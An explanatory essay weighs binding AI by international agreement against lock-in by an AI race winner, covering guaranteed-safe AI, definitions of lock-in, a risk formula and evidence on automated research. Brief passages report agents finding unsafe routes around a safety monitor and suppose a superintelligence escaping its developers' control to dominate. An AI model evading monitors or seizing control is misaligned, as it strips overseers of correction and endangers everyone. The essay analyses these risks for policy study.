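# Does declining to bind AI by agreement risk worse lock-in by the winner of an AI race?

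## What do binding and lock-in mean here?

Binding AI by agreement means that several states or companies agree on what AI systems may and may not do, and set up enforcement that none of them can switch off alone. Some people fear that machines would go on enforcing an agreement from the 2020s long after anyone wanted it. One reply is that without an agreement, the winner of a race to build advanced AI might impose its own terms on everyone else, and those could be harder to undo than any treaty.

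Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at least as well and as cheaply. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. An intelligence explosion is very fast, self-reinforcing AI progress that happens because AI does the work of improving AI. A "race winner" is a company, state or coalition that comes out of an intelligence explosion with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

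### The proposal for guaranteed-safe AI

The fullest statement of the idea of a machine-checked rule for AI is an engineering proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It argues that developers of safety-critical AI should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, much as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already must. Testing can find failures, but it can't establish that none remain.

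The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world, including how uncertain that description is. A safety specification defines, in that model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification and issues a certificate, which may be a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

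One of the paper's examples is a service that makes DNA to order. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. The specification requires the service to reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen and to accept those with uses that benefit health. The machine makes a sequence only after a check shows that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound.

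Any such guarantee is limited by the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification inside the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90% over a hundred steps and about 37% over a thousand. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system run for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

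Specifications also vary widely in ambition. At the modest end of the paper's scale, engineers write out a few narrow properties by hand, such as a bound on the chance that a robot hits something. At the other end, a specification would encode everything humans might want in every context, and nobody has anything like that. The argument about freezing depends heavily on which end people have in mind.

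By late 2026 the three parts had advanced unevenly, with proof-writing moving fastest. In September, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model had turned a 129-page proof, which had taken people months to verify, into a form that a computer can check. Deciding what to prove is harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of AI agents built on language models and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's whole task. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning, and a correct proof of a mistranslated rule gives no protection. In another study a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5%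 of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. These figures rest on one or two studies each, and newer models may do better.

World models have a similar weakness. Yu (2026) reviewed 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concluded that accurate prediction alone does not make a world model safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions.

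There is also a limit that no progress will remove. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether it may run. If a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one, then it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. Certifying that the program is safe would therefore prove the conjecture. No procedure can settle every question of this kind, so a gatekeeper that requires checkable evidence and never clears an unsafe program must fail to clear some safe ones. A time limit makes every case decidable, but in the worst case the check takes about as much computation as running the program for the whole period.

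Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that such cases are rare unless someone constructs them on purpose. A gatekeeper can also use a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, as long as the rules leave some programs that it may either admit or refuse. Rivals making an agreement can bargain over that middle group. Refusing every program that nobody can prove safe is the cautious default, but it also closes off the most options.

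The political prospects for such an agreement have worsened. Dalrymple launched a programme on these ideas at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and it has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was to demonstrate a "gatekeeper" AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits, and so build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such a gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, which left little reason to fund a separate team to develop the machine learning. ARIA cancelled that £18 million strand. By May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and the programme now concentrates on verification tools and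 cybersecurity. The tools may therefore mature without any agreement for them to enforce.

### What changes when rivals agree and machines enforce

A company that writes a safety specification for its own systems can rewrite it at any time. When several powers adopt a specification together, no party can revise it alone, and each needs to know that the others are complying.

Formal proof helps with the second. A proof can be extremely hard to find, but a small program can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that such a program needs only a few hundred lines of code. A state therefore doesn't have to trust its rival's engineers to trust their certificate. The paper compares this to nuclear treaties, which some states could ratify because each could verify what the others were doing with their nuclear material. It adds that the acceptable level of risk should ideally be set through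 collective deliberation.

Even after verifying that everyone is complying with an agreement, a party may still expect a rival to defect later. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one side could profit by breaking it later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman speculate in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could solve this problem. Parties with different values would jointly design AI systems that embody their compromise, then give those systems enough power, including military power, to uphold it. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), describes a treaty version in which two countries verify that all their military and law-enforcement AI obeys the treaty. Such systems could keep a political order in place for very long periods, whether it was created by a treaty or imposed by a tyrant.

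Bad agreements often end without anyone winning a vote to amend them. A court reads an old clause in light of facts its drafters never imagined, officials stop enforcing a rule that nobody will defend, or a generation with different habits lets a custom die. As a last resort, a state withdraws and accepts the consequences. The worry about binding is that machine enforcement could close off most of these exits at once. MacAskill compares an AGI that guards a constitution to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret it, in place of a living Supreme Court.

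A binding agreement could freeze current interests, mistakes and moral views. The parties negotiating it would be those who hold the chips and laboratories at that moment, and a cap on computing power that stops reckless training also preserves the lead of whoever was ahead when it took effect. Mistakes could be frozen because a specification can seldom define "harm" outright. Its drafters would use a measurable proxy, and proxies that track harm well in normal conditions tend to stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against them. Moral views might be the worst thing to fix. MacAskill raises the possibility that moral progress depends on new generations who do not simply inherit their elders' values. People who can design their successors, most of whom will probably be AI, could end that process by building the norms of the day into them.

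The worry about lock-in is a much stronger objection to some agreements than to others. A rule that DNA synthesisers must be unable to make certain pathogens would restrict later generations little, even if it lasted for centuries. A comprehensive specification of human good would restrict them a great deal, and its errors would be harder to find. A binding agreement can also leave room for change. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to resist all but a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. ARIA's programme lists among its open problems how to keep specifications legitimate and contestable after deployment. Amendment rules might not work once machines enforce the agreement, but the worry about lock-in does not by itself show that they would fail.

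### Three accounts of lock-in

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses "lock-in" for a point at which key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

Finnveden and colleagues reject this definition because it requires a decision about whose abilities count. If the beings in charge were made to dislike certain changes, for example, it is unclear whether they are unable to make those changes or only unwilling. They define lock-in by predictability instead. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. The probabilities are those an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Human extinction counts as lock-in under this definition, and so would many independent groups leaving for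 space in different directions, if that made global coordination permanently impossible.

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to occur, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future will be. On this view, lock-in is a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp boundary. A locked-in state can still change. MacAskill points out that if either the United States or China became the global hegemon, its way of governing might change dramatically over time, yet which of them had prevailed could still shape the long run.

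The accounts usually agree, but they differ over a ruler who could change course and never will. For example, a race winner with a loyal machine army might keep the power to restore elections with a single order, yet have a character that makes it all but certain the order will never come. Under Ord's wording, whether this is lock-in depends on whose power we consider, since the change is nearly impossible for the subjects and trivially easy for the ruler. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would call it lock-in from the moment the victory made the outcome predictable. MacAskill would too, provided the race could have gone another way. The term ought to cover rulers of this kind, who are among its central cases.

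If every serious contender would have built the same regime, its subjects would be just as trapped, so Ord's phrase would still fit them. But the victory would have resolved little uncertainty about the regime, and the regime would not have depended on who won.

The account based on uncertainty is the most useful of the three for comparing a treaty with a race winner, because it measures how open the future remains rather than anyone's formal powers. But, as its proposers admit, it can make a society that rashly fixed its first guess look as locked in as one that reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument. Similarly, a treaty that people renew every decade because they still agree with it may look like one they cannot escape. Capturing that difference requires a second notion, entrenchment, which is how hard an arrangement is to change, judged by who can change it, by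 what procedure, and what they would have to give up to do so.

### Four questions about any arrangement

People who call an arrangement "permanent" or "flexible" often conflate four things that can vary independently: who can change it, by what procedure, how long it lasts, and how much of the world it covers.

The ruler with the machine army shows why the first two questions need separate answers. A change takes only one order, so by that measure the regime is more flexible than any democracy, but only the ruler can give the order. A treaty among a dozen powers might let many parties propose a change while making each of them a veto holder, meaning a party whose consent the change requires. The treaty would spread power far more widely but could still be very hard to amend.

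An arrangement may last for less or more time than its formal term suggests. A treaty with no end date can collapse within a few years, and MacAskill warns that a government sure of only ten years in power can use them to secure the next twenty. The default also matters a lot, because an ordinary rule continues if nobody acts, while a rule with a reauthorization clause expires unless the parties renew it.

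Coverage means both the territory an arrangement reaches and the range of conduct it governs. A worldwide ban on a single class of weapon covers a lot of territory but very little conduct, so it can be permanent and nearly impossible to amend while leaving almost everything else about the future open. A regime that controls all armies, laws and schools can foreclose far more, even with a short term, because the people in charge decide what anyone will be able to change when the term runs out.

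## What is the argument against declining to bind, and how can the two risks be compared?

A binding agreement that might harden for good looks like a bad gamble if the future would otherwise stay open. The reply to that worry is that it probably wouldn't stay open. The argument has five premises:

1. A race to build advanced AI without an agreement may leave one winner.
2. The winner could make its terms last, and might choose to.
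3. A bargain among several parties would be easier to change than a winner's terms.
4. Rivals can reach such a bargain and keep it.
5. No other available option entrenches less.

All five have to hold. Even if a race would probably end in permanent dictatorship, binding would be the wrong response if no bargain were available, or if a looser arrangement could stop the race while closing off fewer options.

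Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the closest recent statement of the argument. It contrasts two near futures. In one, the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which would otherwise dominate. In the other, they make no deal, one pulls ahead, and the loser ends up with nothing because it is too late to negotiate. A safety specification would govern AI systems rather than resources, but it has the same timing problem.

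### Bostrom's singleton and MacAskill's paradox

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) described a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its supremacy and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A group that gained a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop others from catching up. Bostrom thought the group's rule might never end if surveillance and mind control also let it head off every internal challenge.

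The same note contains an early form of the argument for binding. A state or elite that gets a decisive technological lead might harm everyone else or take enormous resources for itself, whereas a singleton set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

But a singleton doesn't need a ruler. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, and even a moral code that spreads because its followers give each other preferential treatment. A safety specification might also qualify if no state could switch off its enforcement and it governed enough of what matters. In that case, Bostrom's main warning would apply to the treaty as much as to a conqueror. When a single state goes bad, rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people can leave, and better-run countries give reformers a model. A bad singleton has nothing outside it to provide these checks. A narrow specification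 would leave most of them in place, since states could keep competing over everything it didn't cover.

William MacAskill, also a philosopher, describes a "lock-in paradox" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which a society may have to make a few of its arrangements permanent to stop its values as a whole from being fixed for good. The book's chapter on value lock-in recommends keeping many moral views alive while people work out, perhaps over centuries, which are right. MacAskill doubts that free competition between cultures would do this, because the ideologies that produced the greatest military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress the rest. So "an entirely laissez-faire approach would not be possible". One suggestion is international norms that stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market.

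MacAskill also argues in the book that if everyone could see that nobody would be able to lock in their values, there would be less pressure to race, and so less temptation to skimp on precautions or use force. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, quotes this passage and objects that MacAskill and the movement around him are presuming to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. Many people hold moral views that are neither exploratory nor open-minded, and Schliesser expects them to resist institutions built to promote such values. This is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because an assurance against lock-in removes the pressure to race only if those people believe and accept it.

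The economist Robin Hanson made the most direct objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). Hanson thinks MacAskill conflates two ways in which values might stop changing. A single power with stable values might take over the world, or competition among many groups might gradually select the fittest values. MacAskill proposes regulation to deal with the second. But a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to make them all wait while people reflect, could cause the first. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under free competition. AIER, a free-market institute, similarly objected in a hostile review of MacAskill's book that only a world government could delay technology everywhere.

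The objection is serious for any plan that requires someone to hold back whole nations for centuries. It has less force against a ban on a few dangerous acts, with several states sharing the enforcement. Schliesser suggests something similar in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, which calls for institutions that prevent empire and sustain cultural diversity. Hanson's preference for competition also depends on his belief that a single power is unlikely to take over quickly, since a takeover would end the competition anyway.

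### What would defeat each premise

MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to make one country or alliance far more powerful than all others, but this prediction fails if rivals stay close to each other. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that the size of the gap matters much more than being first. If Chinese systems always remain nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power. Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, argues that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Weaker powers might also form coalitions against the front-runner, though AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes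 this argument. The most important evidence would be whether leads grow or shrink once AI does most AI research.

A winner might also fail to entrench its terms, or decide against it. Hanson notes that the values of firms, cities and nations often change a great deal even though these have no fixed lifespan, and that software changes and rots even though it never ages. Evidence that advanced AI systems drift from their original goals over many rounds of retraining, with no reliable way to correct them, would weaken the case that a winner's regime would be permanent. So would good reason to expect the winner to show restraint. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) observe in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that the first project to build AGI could give power back, for example by releasing its models, but that this would be the project's own choice.

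MacAskill and Hadshar use a very simple model to show why a bargain among several parties might be safer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of any given democracy has authoritarian impulses. If one leader controls the project, there is a 20% chance of an attempt to make it autocratic. If four leaders would have to collude, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This calculation assumes that each leader's impulses are independent of the others'. If there were even a 5% chance that a shared political trend would bring authoritarian leaders to power in all four countries, the risk would be at least 5%, about thirty times higher. One reader of the note raised a similar problem, arguing that voters often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their compatriots, so a coalition of democracies might behave like a single electorate with a single point of failure.

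The model also measures how well an arrangement resists takeover, not how easily it can be changed. If corrupting the arrangement requires the agreement of four leaders, repairing it may require the same. Short terms could help, but they carry their own risk. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, proposes that the leading country call a one-month constitutional convention, which could adopt a constitution for a year and then renegotiate. He also warns that minimal shared norms can lead step by step to much deeper lock-in, and a commenter replied that a series of ever longer constitutions would do just that. To refute the claim that bargains are easier to change, a critic would need to show that they usually harden in this way, or that their veto holders block repairs more reliably than a ruler would.

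Whether rivals can reach a bargain depends partly on their attitude to risk. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of winning a race that would leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, the gamble is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000. Both would accept that split as long as neither side's chance of winning was above about 92%. But a government that valued every extra unit equally would consider the gamble worth 5,000.5 units, and would very slightly prefer to race. Even two governments that wanted the deal might be unable to keep it if either could build a decisive lead in secret.

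The remaining claim is that no alternative would entrench power less. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill says the case for a joint project depends on the realistic alternatives and names three: an American government project, private companies under regulation, and a global project led by the United Nations. MacAskill tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies, but admits it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. If regulation could keep competing companies safe without producing a winner, the argument for binding would fail.

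It is also unclear what counts as a bargain. MacAskill's proposal would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Releasing model weights or changing what the AI is aligned to would need a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. People outside the coalition might see little difference between this arrangement and a race winner with partners.

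### Putting the two risks in one formula

Most of these premises are matters of degree, so it helps to write them as probabilities. Without an agreement, the chance of lasting lock-in is

L = w·e + (1 − w)·m

Here w is the chance that a race leaves one winner, e is the chance that such a winner entrenches its terms, and m is the chance of lock-in with no winner. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how lock-in without a winner could happen if advanced technology made territory much easier to defend than to conquer. The existing division of power could then last indefinitely, and conquest would no longer remove bad regimes.

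If several powers try to bind AI, the chance of lasting lock-in becomes

s·b + (1 − s)·(L + d)

where s is the chance that a bargain holds, b is the chance that a bargain which holds then hardens for good, and d is the added risk from a failed attempt. Failure might add risk if talks gave cover to a side that was cheating, or if a winner later captured the machinery of enforcement. It might also reduce risk, by leaving behind inspection methods and habits of contact, in which case d would be negative.

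The numbers that follow are invented and only show how the comparison works. With w = 0.3, e = 0.6 and m = 0.1, a race with a winner contributes 0.18 and a race without one contributes 0.07, so L = 0.25. Suppose a bargain that holds has a 15% chance of hardening for good (b = 0.15) and an attempt has a 20% chance of success (s = 0.2). If failure costs nothing, the attempt brings the risk down from 0.25 to 0.23. If failure does add risk, the attempt is worthwhile only when

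d < s·(L − b) / (1 − s)

which here means d below 0.025. The margin depends heavily on the chance of success:

| Chance that a bargain holds (s) | Risk of lock-in if failure costs nothing (d = 0) | Largest added risk from failure (d) before the attempt backfires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.245 | about 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

When d is zero and b is below L, the attempt helps however small s is. A low chance of success makes the benefit small but can't turn it into a loss. The objection "It will never happen" is therefore weak unless the person making it can also explain how a failed attempt would do harm.

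The formula also shows that b, the risk from a bargain, should be compared with L, the risk from declining to bind. People usually compare b with e, the risk from a winner's rule, but declining to bind doesn't guarantee a winner. A bargain with a 40% chance of hardening would be less likely to last forever than the rule of a winner with a 60% chance of entrenching. It would still be worse than declining to bind, which carries a risk of only 25% on these numbers, so any increase in the chance of reaching the bargain would raise the risk of lock-in.

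The result therefore depends heavily on w, the chance of a single winner. If w fell from 0.3 to 0.1, L would drop to 0.15, the same as b, and even an attempt with no drawbacks would gain nothing. If w stayed at 0.3 but m, the chance of lock-in without a winner, rose to 0.3, L would rise to 0.39 and the case for binding would be much stronger. Someone can therefore doubt that a race would leave one winner and still favour an agreement.

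### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every locked-in outcome as equally bad. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against sorting futures into good and worthless ones, partly because different groups may end up dividing the future's resources between them. Outcomes can instead be weighted by severity. If permanent lock-in under a bargain were half as bad as lock-in after a race, b would count as 0.075, and the largest acceptable added risk from the attempt would rise from 0.025 to about 0.044. Lock-in under a bargain could also be the worse outcome. A comprehensive moral code enforced everywhere might be worse than several regional regimes that never change, since people could compare the regimes and perhaps move between them.

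The invented numbers above cover only lasting political orders, so they also leave out other dangers. A joint project might be slow and bureaucratic, and MacAskill lists incompetence that leads to an AI takeover among its possible drawbacks. But pooled resources might also give it a larger lead, and so more time to pause when something looks wrong. An attempt to bind could therefore lower the risk of a permanent regime while raising the risk of catastrophe, or lower both. Finnveden and colleagues count human extinction as a form of lock-in, so anyone using their definition would have to include it in L, b and d.

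Finally, the formula leaves out the possibility that a successful bargain only delays the race. Forethought warns that if both sides know a deal will soon expire, they may race for the stronger position at the next negotiation, and the deal may unravel early. If there is a chance r that a bargain holds for some years and then collapses into the same race, the risk after an initial success is b + r·L. With r at 0.4, another invented number, the risk is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, the same as if no bargain had been tried.

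Delay could still be worthwhile if it made the race that followed safer. MacAskill argues for short, renewable pauses because leaders deciding whether to extend them would have better information and far better AI advice than anyone has now. If the extra years cut the risk from a later race to 0.15, the total after an initial success would be 0.21. But if chips and research ideas piled up during the pause, the race might resume with a sudden jump, and the later risk could be higher than if the rivals had never paused.

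## Would an AI race leave one winner?

No AI company has a large lead today. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for about two years, according to *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026). Whether a race would leave one winner depends largely on what happens to gaps of that size once AI does AI research.

### How a few months' lead could become dominance

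Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. While progress is steady, that lead amounts to three months of improvement, which customers may barely notice. Then the leader's AI becomes able to do most of the research itself, and the leader's progress speeds up tenfold. In the three months before the rival reaches the same point, the leader makes thirty months of progress at the old pace. The rival's systems are then two and a half years behind by that measure, although the rival is still only three months behind by the calendar.

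If progress keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing. In a simple model of an intelligence explosion, capability grows in proportion to 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is the date when the explosion peaks. A rival that follows the same path g months later has capability in proportion to 1/(T + g − t), so the leader is more capable by a factor of

1 + g/(T − t)

A leader three months ahead of its rival is 1.25 times as capable a year before the peak, twice as capable three months before it, and 31 times as capable three days before it.

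No real process could follow this formula all the way to T, where capability would be infinite. Progress would slow at some point, and the rival would then start to catch up. Unless the leader interferes with the rival, its advantage lasts about as long as the original gap. To win the race, the leader would have to use a few months of superiority to gain a lasting advantage.

Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a few months' lead when AI matches human researchers would soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. The police and the armed forces might then have to rely on that company's AI to protect them from the same AI. Or the company could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure other governments about its AI, also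 accepts that a small lead might compound into a much larger one, though it calls the military capabilities at issue speculative.

MacAskill and Hadshar extend the argument from capability to political power in a note first published as Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. Whoever builds AGI first has to decide what it will obey. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say, which would give the board control of the AGI and the systems it goes on to build. If the intelligence explosion is large enough, superintelligence soon follows. The project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm every other military without bloodshed. It could stop competing projects by sabotage, persuasion or force, and take the resources of space before anyone else. The project would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody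 had set out to create one.

MacAskill and Hadshar call these abilities speculative. They think the likelihood of this outcome depends on how fast the explosion goes, how long it lasts, and how well the project can manage without outside suppliers.

Some of the steps need much more time than others. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income today, and no company earns as much as 1%. A country that began with a quarter would have to grow 27-fold to reach nine-tenths of world output, even if no other economy grew. That is nearly five doublings, which would take almost five years at one doubling a year, a rate far faster than any large economy grows now. To finish within a three-month window, the country's economy would have to double every nineteen days.

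A short lead is therefore unlikely to let the leader outgrow the rest of the world. But sabotaging the nearest rival might take only weeks, and if it worked, the leader would have more time for everything else. So the argument for a single winner depends mainly on whether the leader could hold its rivals back and whether it would try.

A stronger version of the claim leaves out this step. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that the first superintelligence would lead to a global dictatorship whether a democracy or a totalitarian state built it, because whoever controls it can defeat any opposition. In its main example, the head of a superintelligence project at DARPA, an American military research agency, decides to seize power, and nobody can stop them. The example assumes both of the points in dispute, that superintelligence is already running and that no rival has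 anything comparable.

### Why a government is likelier to win than a company

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of project to become dominant. Its government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force once it looks too powerful. A government's own project faces no such check at home. They expect that if a company were about to build AGI first, its government would intervene hastily and without foreign partners.

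Cotra takes the danger from companies more seriously. An army that runs on a company's AI can't easily coerce the company if the AI is loyal to the company's chief executive. The government therefore has an advantage only if it acts before it relies on that AI, and at that point officials may not know how good the company's unreleased systems are. One reader of the essay thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies, and worried that this would also concentrate power.

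The most detailed recent estimate also attributes most of the risk to governments. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published under the pseudonym nonplus (2026), estimates that if superintelligence is built this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, there is about a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of humanity's future. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Takeovers by company leaders come to only about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

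The author combined gut estimates with a small model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gave wide ranges for the results. Dividing the problem into routes makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it doesn't improve the inputs.

The 23% is best read as a rough value for one part of w·e, where w is the chance that a race without an agreement leaves one winner and e covers the winner's success in keeping control. It comes from someone who has thought about the routes in detail, but it would be a mistake to use it as w alone, because it also covers keeping control. It also leaves out some single winners, such as a broad democratic coalition, which would have far more than 25 people in charge. Finally, the estimate assumes that we get superintelligence this century with alignment solved. If the chance of that were 60% (an invented figure), these routes would contribute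 about 14%.

### Why a lead might not be decisive

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could give any state military dominance over a nuclear-armed rival. In his chapter of the RAND Corporation collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he notes that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If a vast advantage in wealth and conventional forces can't overcome those weapons, the added wealth and better drones from AI may not either.

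To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that disarms its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. If there are 200 targets and the attacker has an independent 99.9% chance of destroying each, there is still about an 18% chance that at least one survives. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation, so it could never be confident in the 99.9% figure.

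The defender can keep making the problem harder. Fearon lists decoys, stricter isolation of command systems from outside networks, and submarines in large lakes, where an enemy's antisubmarine forces can't reach them. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't end the threat, because a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes.

The calculation about 200 targets looks less reassuring if one cyberattack could disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that damage to command systems would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. But Fearon admits having no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons.

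Countermeasures such as new submarine bases and communications systems also take years to build, while a leader might be far ahead for only months. Governments would have to take the danger seriously while it still looked hypothetical, so that the defences were in place before the lead opened up.

Even a secure nuclear deterrent works against only some threats. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. This protects a country's capital from invasion, because the defender has more at stake than the invader. It is much less clear that a government would risk its own cities because a rival had automated its factories or begun mining asteroids. The country leading in AI could therefore become dominant without invading anyone, through steps that were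 each too small to fight over. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the others would need a nuclear-armed protector.

Bottlenecks outside software are another reason to doubt that a race would leave one winner. A brilliant design for a drone swarm has no military use until someone builds the factories and trains the forces, and both require thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. Fearon thinks the biggest military advantage may go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best, and that this depends more on its politics than on its AI. Robots that build factories and run supply chains would weaken this objection, but someone would have to build the first ones. Even so, in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half of those who answered the question gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within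 five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews this debate and reports, among other arguments, that espionage could make any lead short-lived. A trained model is a set of files, and a spy who copies them gains in a day what took the leader years to develop. If the stolen model can do AI research, the thief's progress can accelerate as the leader's does. But the thief would still need enough chips to run the model at scale, so theft helps a rival with large data centres far more than one without them. A project that expects spies may also become much harder to steal from by the time its models are worth stealing.

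MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that rival countries might also demand access to the leader's models by threatening war or by withholding parts needed to make advanced chips. This would work less well against an alliance that included the whole chip supply chain.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would go to war over a rival's AI research while superintelligence still sounds like science fiction, especially if the rival has nuclear weapons. They think war would be much more likely if the rival were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the most advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a conflict to start. A race could therefore end in a catastrophic war before anyone won.

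Rendall and colleagues conclude that the effect of superintelligence on the balance of power is very hard to predict. They object that a threat isn't necessarily improbable because it is hard to imagine, and compare people who ask whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be confident in Fearon's countermeasures, but it doesn't show that they would fail. Rendall and colleagues also stress that the winner might not be human. If the developers lost control of a superintelligence, the AI could end up in the dominant position they had been racing for.

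### What the evidence from late 2026 shows

The argument that an AI race would leave one winner depends on AI research speeding up a lot and the gaps between competitors growing as it does. By late 2026, there was much more evidence of the speed-up than of growing gaps.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In September, its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, twice the share in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's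 *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

This falls short of an intelligence explosion. Even if AI did 46% of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.85, times as fast. A three-month lead would then be worth about five and a half months of progress at the old pace. The true effect could be smaller, since 46% is AI's success rate on one group of tasks, not its share of all research. OpenAI expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress behind these measures, and people there still set the priorities and judge the results.

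Under the same formula, a moderate speed-up could turn into a very large one. Research goes ten times as fast when AI does 90% of the work and twenty times as fast at 95%. The last few tasks that only people can do limit the pace of the whole process, so automating them could speed up research abruptly.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR calculated from data released by OpenAI that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. The data cover only one company, so they can't show whether its competitors have fallen behind.

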